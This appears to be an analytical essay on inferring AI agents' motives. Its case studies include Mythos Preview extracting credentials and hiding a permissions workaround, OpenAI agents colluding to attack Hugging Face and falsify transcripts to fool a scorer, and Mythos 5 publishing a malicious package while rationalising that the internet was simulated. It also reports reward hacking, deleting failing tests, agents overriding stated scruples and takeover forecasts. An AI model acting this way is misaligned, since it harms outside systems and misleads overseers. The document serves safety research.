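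The intervention did moderately increase misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's broader automated audits, in which another model tests Claude in many different scenarios. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful system prompts, with smaller increases in deception and in self-preservation or power-seeking. Subtracting random patterns had much less effect, so the change didn't come just from disturbing the model. But a pattern associated with testing may also carry some general caution, and subtracting it could make a model less careful without changing how it represents the situation.

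Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. Misaligned behaviour again increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse, but power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The Decoder describes a related experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing remarks about being tested increased covert rule-breaking, and adding such remarks reduced it.

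So in some settings, suspicion partly explains behavior that appears to come from a model's stated principles. For the blackmail refusal, the evidence points the other way but is not conclusive. If the agent in the rented-machines example returned its spares on Friday and explained that they belonged to the research group, the group would have the same problem, because the explanation could be sincere and the agent might still keep the machines on a job it believed was real.

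### Mythos Preview's search for credentials

The investigators had studied good behavior by Opus 4.6 that might have had a less creditable cause, but Mythos Preview had behaved badly, and they wanted to know whether the cause was worse than it appeared. In one session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the credentials to sign the change. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

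During the search, sparse autoencoder features for security risks and unsafe code became active. The verbalizer's descriptions included "a secret exfiltration mechanism" and the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model was somewhat aware that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but that neither tool gave clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

Most of this could simply reflect the content of the commands. The features that were active alongside these are better evidence of motive. One responded to persistence after failure, others to trying a fallback method or changing approach, and another to finding a reward. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to finish the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk. None of the features Anthropic describes from this session concerned keeping the credentials for later use.

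Anthropic also tested the effect of the feature for unsafe code. Suppressing it made the model try to complete the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Strengthening it also reduced the search, but the model often stopped and refused on the grounds that the task was unsafe. The feature seems both to make the model consider the search and to discourage it from searching. An auditor who took its activation as a sign of intent would therefore be wrong about at least part of its effect.

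Other experiments looked at destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked the model to delete. Researchers restarted recorded sessions just before the harmful step and found that the model was less likely to take that step if it thought first. Strengthening patterns associated with peacefulness or relaxation led to less thinking and more destruction. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or carefulness had the opposite effect. The destructive actions therefore look more like haste than the execution of a plan, although a reminder of the risks might also deter an agent with a plan.

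The effects of training fit the same account. Anthropic compared the final model with the version that had learned only to predict text. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked had increased, while concealment and destructive actions had decreased modestly. In some cases, researchers traced the unwanted behaviour to training data that had rewarded very similar behaviour. A model can learn such a habit without having any view about the value of access in general.

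### Signs of concealment

In a few sessions, early versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done. One needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit, so it found a workaround and set the workaround to delete itself afterwards. It left a comment saying that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. Anthropic grants that the explanation is technically plausible, but features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbalizer described it as "cleanup to avoid detection".

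An audit seems most useful in a case like this, where the model's stated reason was innocent and two tools pointed to another one. However, both tools read the same activations, and the model had called its own plan "sneaky" earlier in the session, which could have influenced the later descriptions. Ordinary clean-up scripts written after an authorized change would make a good comparison.

In another session, a safety filter blocked an early version of the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave the setting for the user to add. Features for secrecy and breaking policy became active, but the verbalizer described the plan as legitimate, with the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic thinks the features reflected the model getting round a check, while the descriptions showed that it didn't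 think this was wrong. This explanation reasonably reconciles the two findings, but an investigator with only one of the tools could have reached quite a different view of the motive.

In a third case, the model had been told not to look at the answer to an estimation problem but came across it by accident. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, which supports the claim that this was an accident. It then used the answer and widened its stated margin of error, reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The audit also found active features for avoiding suspicion, but the written reasoning had already made the purpose fairly clear.

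Anthropic also found apparent thoughts about grading that the model never wrote down. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, small programs that automate steps in a document. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The verbalizer described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". A person reading the script might guess the same, since the line did nothing else. In a second training run, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, and the verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader. The sparse autoencoder showed no sign of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer because the idea recurred so often, but the idea could have come from the model's instructions, which stated that most of its reward depended on passing tests. Anthropic didn't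 test whether thoughts about a grader influenced the model in either case.

Anthropic is fairly confident that all these incidents were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, and that no version of the model was pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. The concealment is consistent with this, because hiding that it broke a rule can help a model get credit for a task. But the concealment makes the conduct more worrying than haste alone would. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such cover-ups in the final version.

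Even if the model had no unrelated goal, it could still have been seeking power as a means to finishing its task. The inspections provide some evidence of why Mythos Preview began searching, but not of when it would have stopped. Anthropic could have tested this by restarting the session, making a working signature available after the first few steps, and checking whether the model kept looking for credentials it no longer needed.

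## The Hugging Face attack and the motive read from the agents' reasoning

After the attack on Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open AI models and datasets, investigators had to infer the motives of hundreds of OpenAI agents almost entirely from what the agents had written and done. Anthropic, by contrast, could rerun Mythos Preview's sessions and inspect its activations.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them, nearly all running on the research model, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages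 and files in under a week, and pooled credentials, access and tools. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the attack on July 21. In an early reading of the motive, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said the models had broken in to steal the answers to their test. One of the questions for the company in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the model had rationalized its behaviour.

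OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test scored their work.

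### Why the investigators revised the motive

The order of events is the best evidence for the revision. Within hours of setting up their main message board on July 8, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. The attack began more than two days later, when an agent that wanted only the answer had no reason to break into another company for it.

The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Many had tasks in which exploiting the specified weakness could not yield the flag. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from records of other runs on Hugging Face.

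The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. Someone who knew this, and saw agents with correct answers collecting another company's credentials, might well have concluded that the agents wanted access for its own sake. The chain of thought revealed that their false belief about the scorer connected the attack to the test.

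Wijk and colleagues also examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and tag every motive each agent expressed.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
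| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the table is little help in deciding whether the scorer or the answers was the main motive. Kimi's emails to investors had already shown that how often a model mentions a reason is a poor guide to how much it matters. When Sol had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators think these two motives were often hard to separate, and they didn't have time to check the tags carefully.

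One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines running its test, and it sent other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access for general use would have had less reason to stop. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

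OpenAI's figures allow a broader comparison. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The ratio of the two rates is

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned on the board as a task that some model had solved. This is evidence for a motive tied to the test, because an agent seeking access for almost any other purpose would want it whether or not its task was solvable. But agents with solvable tasks may have finished before they found the board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports this alternative explanation, since agents that did more reasoning were more likely to take part.

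OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident. It also accepts that thoughts about the scorer kept agents working on Hugging Face days after they had the flag. The two motives may belong to different stages. Messages on the board were mostly about finding valid solutions in its first hours, but by July 10 most were about ways to trick the scorer.

Some agents had no definite plan. The one that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even the logs of failed runs "could have novel exploration" and that it could help others. Wijk and colleagues often found this sort of broad hope, which doesn't fit especially well with either the answers or the scorer as the motive.

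### Helping peers and overriding scruples

Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, but the wider record contains many examples of agents doing so. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing.

It is harder to say whether this was altruism. One agent with a large budget left hesitated over such an experiment, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it anyway for having already seen the flag, so it was giving up little. Another wrote, "We should obey collective", which sounds more like deference. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment dropped its own attempt because the attempt might keep it from passing.

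OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this training led to the unauthorized communication. The agents' talk of helping peers may come from the same habit of teamwork. Still, that habit could lead an agent to spend its budget on another agent's task, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents trying to free-ride.

The agents often recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Another accepted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason bears on whether the attack was allowed. This looks like biased reasoning, although the agent was unusually frank about the objection it was setting aside.

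OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to give permission.

Some agents refused to take part. Others limited what they did. One avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person what was going on, and none of them did.

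Confusion about the instructions was a serious rival explanation in Palisade's shutdown experiments. It is a weaker one here, because Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. However, they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, and finding no cases in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. For agents that knew the hack was not intended, model forensics would classify the behaviour as misalignment rather than a mistake, but that would not establish why they wanted the access.

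### Records that the agents could alter

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of actions, showing either a command the agent didn't run or a result the command didn't produce. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique. Their search missed some cases, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. They also can't rule out subtler falsifications, but they argue that agents capable of these would probably have left some cases of intermediate severity, and they found none.

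OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account, because they found the altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have used the same kind of transcript. The two groups may mean different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. If OpenAI has unaffected copies, comparing them with the transcripts would be a good way to find falsifications that the investigators missed.

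The chain of thought matters more than the record of commands for judging motive, and the agents seem not to have manipulated it. They planned their deceptions openly in it, and one wondered whether the scorer would see its reasoning, writing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators searched for agents that discussed manipulating their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none, but this search would have missed an agent that left out a motive without mentioning that it was doing so. A false record of actions also removes one of the best checks on a stated reason, which is whether the agent's actions fit it.

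The agents appear to have aimed their deception at software. Whenever the investigators saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, it wanted to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often thought about getting past automated security checks. They rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and even the clearest examples were fairly weak, such as giving a malicious code change a harmless description.

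This is only a little reassuring about the agents' attitude to people, because an agent that expects only a machine to check its work has little reason to think about deceiving a person. A falsified transcript also misleads a human reader as much as it misleads a scorer.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board by then, but they can't rule it out.

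### GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model.

Sol made serious mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its account of the code change with the harmless description didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review this behaviour, and it suggested that the first one might have overstated the problem. Part of its reasoning was that the agents on the board had given their approval, which was the same error made by the agent that accepted "GO" as authorization.

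Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol may have given them too charitable a picture, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. This is another reason to put more weight on the order of events than on the motive tags. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the investigators' reconstructed times were accurate to within a few minutes, but no similar check exists for what an agent wanted.

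The number of agents can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Running separate agents on one model is similar to sampling repeatedly from that model. For example, the agent that founded the main message board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. This is good evidence of a general tendency to seek out other agents.

Once agents read the same board, they stop being independent. The 100 agents in the table joined after more than two days of messages about the scorer, and some may have picked up their reasons there. If the tags of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth about

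n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones as evidence of what the model tends to want. With 100 agents and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, that is about five. Sol's habits as a reader would add to the correlation, because one misunderstanding could affect all 100 tags.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the investigators could not question it, resample its decisions or edit its situation, which would have been the most helpful tests. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Its authors acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders in influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

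### OpenAI's explanation from training

The investigators looked at what the agents were trying to achieve, while OpenAI mostly looked at why its models were inclined to behave this way. OpenAI names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

In one example OpenAI gives from training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time, and received a reward. The reward would have encouraged it to seek more access the next time a task was blocked. OpenAI found that this sort of probing and the more serious forms of unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

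These trends support OpenAI's explanation but don't prove it. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its search for similar behaviour, and it says only that the rewards may have contributed. Its explanation is also compatible with the investigators' reading. Training could have produced a habit of seeking access whenever a task is blocked, and a belief about the scorer could have led the agents to target Hugging Face.

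OpenAI ran something close to a counterfactual edit. It built a new evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. The tendency therefore depends heavily on the situation. As with the shutdown experiments, though, clear instructions can suppress a motive without removing it.

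Cotra's personal view is more pessimistic than the joint report's. She considers the incident more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, citing the scale of the cooperation, the ambition of the projects and the efforts to tamper with records. She expects that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and worries that they could build on it until they controlled the company. But she accepts that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term.

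Her forecast doesn't require the agents to have had a secret aim in July. The doubtful step is from wanting a pass to wanting lasting control. If the July agents wanted only a pass, developers might prevent a repetition by fixing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for stopping. If training has taught models that access is worth having in general, those changes would remove what prompted this attack, but models would still tend to seek access.

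### Preparation, power-seeking or both

The agents sought access to improve their score, but they broke the rules of the task to get it. The instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one piece of software, so another company's credentials went far beyond what the task warranted. Whether this was also power-seeking depends on whether the agents wanted the access as a general resource.

Many agents wanted access for a narrower purpose, such as finding records that would show how the scorer judged other runs, even though they had no right to it. But Sol tagged 66 of the 100 joiners as interested in infrastructure or credentials more generally, and the investigators paraphrase one agent as thinking that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. OpenAI likewise found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials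 that might help the group. This is instrumental power-seeking even if every agent's final aim was a passing score.

As with the rented machines, it would help to know whether the agents gave up their access after the job, but the July records contain little evidence on this. The agents didn't know that their flags were good enough, so nobody saw what they would have done with credentials they no longer needed. Many stopped running abruptly early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. One agent considered replacing an expired credential but decided to wait. Another just told the board that a credential no longer worked.

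According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems.

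## Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious software package

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents by the next day and reported them on July 30. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, published a malicious software package that real machines installed. Unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic still had the model and could question it, rerun it and inspect its activations.

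Throughout the run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this and described the incident as closer to an operational failure, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that account on September 9. The company now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote, and explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

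Model forensics uses what a model believed to distinguish a mistake from misalignment. But Mythos 5 may have held a belief that it avoided examining, and such a case fits neither category well.

### How the model came to look for money

In a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a flag. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet reachable. The prompt also didn't list which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881.

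Mythos 5 then read in a document that one of the fictional company's users would periodically install a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the user's machine to install it. The designers of the exercise may have intended this solution, but Anthropic isn't sure.

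The model needed an email address to publish on PyPI, and it looked for a phone number to get one. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. Each step served the next one in the plan, but someone who saw only these steps might suspect the agent of gathering identities and funds, the kind of resources that Omohundro expected an agent to need for almost any goal. Mythos 5 tried only briefly to get money, and went ahead without any once it found a free email service that worked. This fits a narrow purpose, but it isn't a strong test, because the model never obtained money that it could have kept.

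The package ran on 15 machines. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One company's scanner leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The run timed out while the model was preparing another package.

The database is harder to explain as a step in the plan, since its owner wasn't the target. But Mythos 5 treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise, so it may have expected their data to lead to the flag.

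### Reading the run

Mythos 5 came closest to recognizing that the internet was real at action 81, when it ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

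To test whether the model could recognize such evidence, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as real. In its chain of thought during the run, the model clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%. Excluding that 27% barely narrows the gap, because the model labelled only about 1.5% of the remaining outputs as real.

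Some gap would have been reasonable. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and Mythos 5 had correctly recognized that the exercise itself was simulated, while the copies saw each output without that background. Suppose that the model started with a 1% chance that the internet was real, and that each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. If the outputs were independent, then after n of them

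odds that the internet is real = (1 ÷ 99) × 2ⁿ

Ten outputs would bring the odds that the environment was real to about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Actual outputs partly repeat the same evidence, so the estimate should rise more slowly, but the run produced hundreds of them. Together, they should have outweighed a good initial reason to believe in a simulation long before the package went live.

Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation by assuming the simulation was larger than it had thought. After finding a number of real internet domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". If a simulation can contain anything that the real internet contains, every output is equally likely whether the environment is simulated or real. The 2 in the formula then becomes a 1, and further evidence doesn't change the estimate.

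Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also considers the model negligent, because Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though parts of its plan, such as the search for cryptocurrency, were unlikely to belong to such an exercise. In five places, the model saw signs that the internet was real and concluded that its next step would work either way. Anthropic thinks this may reflect a broader indifference. But the model was not considering a harmful action in any of the five, and whether a service works is a separate question from whether using it hurts anyone.

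Language models graded most of the text in these experiments, and the researchers couldn't check all of the grading by hand. They are most confident in results that compare a grader's output across conditions, and less confident in any single percentage. The comparison of 1% with 79% isn't quite that kind of result, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the model in the run could write freely. Still, grading errors would have to be enormous to explain the gap. The simulation story also persuaded other readers, including one of Anthropic's automated monitors.

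### Public and private answers

The researchers then paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The rate stayed around 60% until action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the package went live around action 1,400. Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly took potentially harmful actions, and the decline as a sign that its own activity biased how it later read the evidence.

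The answers also shifted each time the system compacted the model's record of the run, replacing earlier material with a shorter version because the record had grown too long. Admissions fell to almost nothing after the first compaction, around action 870, and jumped to about 40% after the second, around action 1,690, although the internet was real throughout. An investigator who asked only once could have reached opposite conclusions about what Mythos 5 believed, depending on whether they asked before or after the second compaction.

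Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers) than when they asked it in the ordinary way (13%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with humans, though it acknowledges that the effect isn't large. The promise of privacy may also lead the model to admit more by implying that there is something to confess. Researchers could measure how many admissions the wording produces by itself by asking the same private question in a run that really was simulated.

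Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time when answering right after a dangerous action and 17% of the time otherwise. A rationalizing model might well show this pattern, but a four-point difference is weak evidence of rationalization.

When Mythos 5 admitted possible harm, it usually did so only as a hedge, such as a 10% chance. The researchers then asked why it was continuing, and these answers were the most telling. In 56% of cases, it retreated and claimed the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, at action 81, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

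Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That is slightly too strong, because a model could honestly change its mind between them. But Mythos 5 had received no new evidence about the internet, only a reminder of what its estimate implied, and it seems to have lowered the estimate because it was inconvenient. This is good evidence of biased reasoning, even if we don't know which answer was sincere.

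### Stronger evidence and the same actions

The researchers tested whether the belief in a simulation affected what Mythos 5 did, which neither reading nor questioning can show. They restarted the run at action 58, when the model was only exploring the systems it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real or more simulated, for example by changing information about security certificates, and let the model take five more turns.

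At action 67, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whether the edit suggested a real internet, suggested a simulated one, or was left out. In one replay, it wrote that the site looked like the real one "or a very complete simulation" and that it was "proceeding regardless".

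If the model found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. Attacks did not become rarer, which is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's July account. However, the 88% is the share of replays in which the model mentioned that it might be in a simulation, and it doesn't measure how likely the model thought that was. Mythos 5 might have gone from being nearly certain of a simulation to thinking one was only probable, and still have considered that enough to make the attack acceptable. Its answers to a follow-up question fit this reading. Evidence of reality raised the share of answers that acknowledged an effect on real people or systems only from 10% to 17%, and the margins of error overlapped.

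A more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. The researchers added one line to an output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

Mythos 5 behaved more like a model that wanted the flag and would stop only when it could no longer call its target fake than like one that was indifferent to harm or wanted accounts and access for their own sake. A wholly indifferent model would have carried on, and one that wanted access for its own sake would have had little reason to look for a simulated substitute. But even this account of Mythos 5 may be too generous, because Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in a separate incident the same model continued an attack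 despite repeated information that its targets were real people.

The rates depend on how the researchers set up each replay. When they looked at only the next turn after action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. They also gave the same transcript to other models, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 never went ahead. So the recorded context does not lead every capable model to go ahead with publishing the package. But a model that continues another model's run for a single turn may behave differently from one that took the earlier actions itself.

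### Momentum

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then restarted the run from points near harmful actions.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
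| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half of its effect when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. It suspects that momentum also contributed to the biased reading of new evidence.

An agent might prepare out of momentum, without foresight or a wish for power. It might look for a fourth email provider largely because it has just tried three. In the rented-machines example, an agent that reserved ten spare machines on Monday might reserve ten more on Tuesday just because it did so the day before. It would probably still cite the risk of machines failing, because that is the sort of reason people give.

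The experiment may exaggerate the effect, though. The turns after the reminder seem to have come from the original recording, which had no reminder, so Mythos 5 would have seen a record in which it had apparently read the instruction and ignored it. It may have treated this as a decision it had already made, much as DeepSeek's R1 tried to act consistently with a supposed earlier instance of itself. In a live run, a reminder would usually have stopped the model at once, so it would rarely have reached the situation in the fourth row.

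Any replay may partly continue what the recorded run had begun, so the researchers also simulated the incident from the beginning. An automated auditor ran these simulations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of its harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the remaining 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but maintained that the other party was a bot or an actor. It never took a severely harmful action while stating that both the infrastructure and the other party were real.

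Mythos 5 may act only when it believes that nobody will get hurt, or it may act first and then adopt whatever belief would excuse the action. The 24% fit the second explanation a little better, because the model had given up the claim about the infrastructure and kept only the part it still needed. But the simulation can't settle the matter, because the model was right that the environment was fake in these runs.

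### Where the simulation story may have come from

Many of Claude's training tasks take place on mock websites, where a model is right to say it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used that claim to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive conduct. In one case, it noted that buying a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then bought the ticket on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic thinks that training on mock websites may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

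If so, Mythos 5 may say "this is simulated" partly out of habit. It could easily say this in any situation that resembled its training, so the statement would be weak evidence of a considered belief. But the company doesn't claim to have found the root cause. On certain computer and website tasks, the rate of such excuses fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them.

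Anthropic has firmer evidence about training tasks it left out. Each task contained a real obstacle, and a model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and chose the version without them because employees found it more usable. The company now considers that choice a mistake. In later simulated tests, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher scores mean more bias. A version trained with a broader set of alignment tasks averaged 2.8.

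The missing tasks bear on motive because they taught a model to stop. A model that has seldom been rewarded for giving up has a reason to keep looking for another route, and each new route may require another account or credential. It could gain a lot of access this way without valuing access in general.

### Doubt in the activations

The last of the four methods bypasses the model's words. Anthropic used two tools, its natural language autoencoder and a simpler one called the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how strongly an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word. To make a template for "perhaps", the researchers find many places where that word occurs in a large body of text, take the activation just before each one, and average them:

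template = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ÷ n

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and n is the number of places. An activation from the run that closely resembles the template scores high for "perhaps", even if the model then writes something else. The lens can therefore detect signs of hedging that don't appear in the sentence itself.

When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no such words in these sentences. The difference is small, since the control rate would account for about seven in ten of those positions. The lens also only scores words, so it can't show what the doubt was about. For example, a model writing about a simulated payment page may be unsure whether the payment will go through.

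The natural language autoencoder gave more specific results. The model's text explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, even though nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the description referred to a real checkout page that had just loaded.

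These descriptions may reflect an unspoken belief of Mythos 5, or the tool's verbalizer may have made the judgement itself. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the outputs to be real. Given an activation full of details from a genuine checkout page, the verbalizer might also judge the page to be real. Its description would then show how the page looks to a reader without the context, rather than what Mythos 5 believed at the time. Running the tool on equally detailed pages from an actual simulation would help distinguish the two explanations.

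The researchers also applied the tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. They looked for signs of rationalization, and counted a sign as stable if it appeared at ten or more tokens in each of at least three of five sets of descriptions. They found a stable sign in 103 of the answers (4%). Some of these descriptions referred to the model as "building a justification for continuing".

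Anthropic gives a benign reading of this result. In these answers, Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued its actions afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text. Repeating the description five times guards somewhat against chance wording but not against this problem, because all five would describe the same argument.

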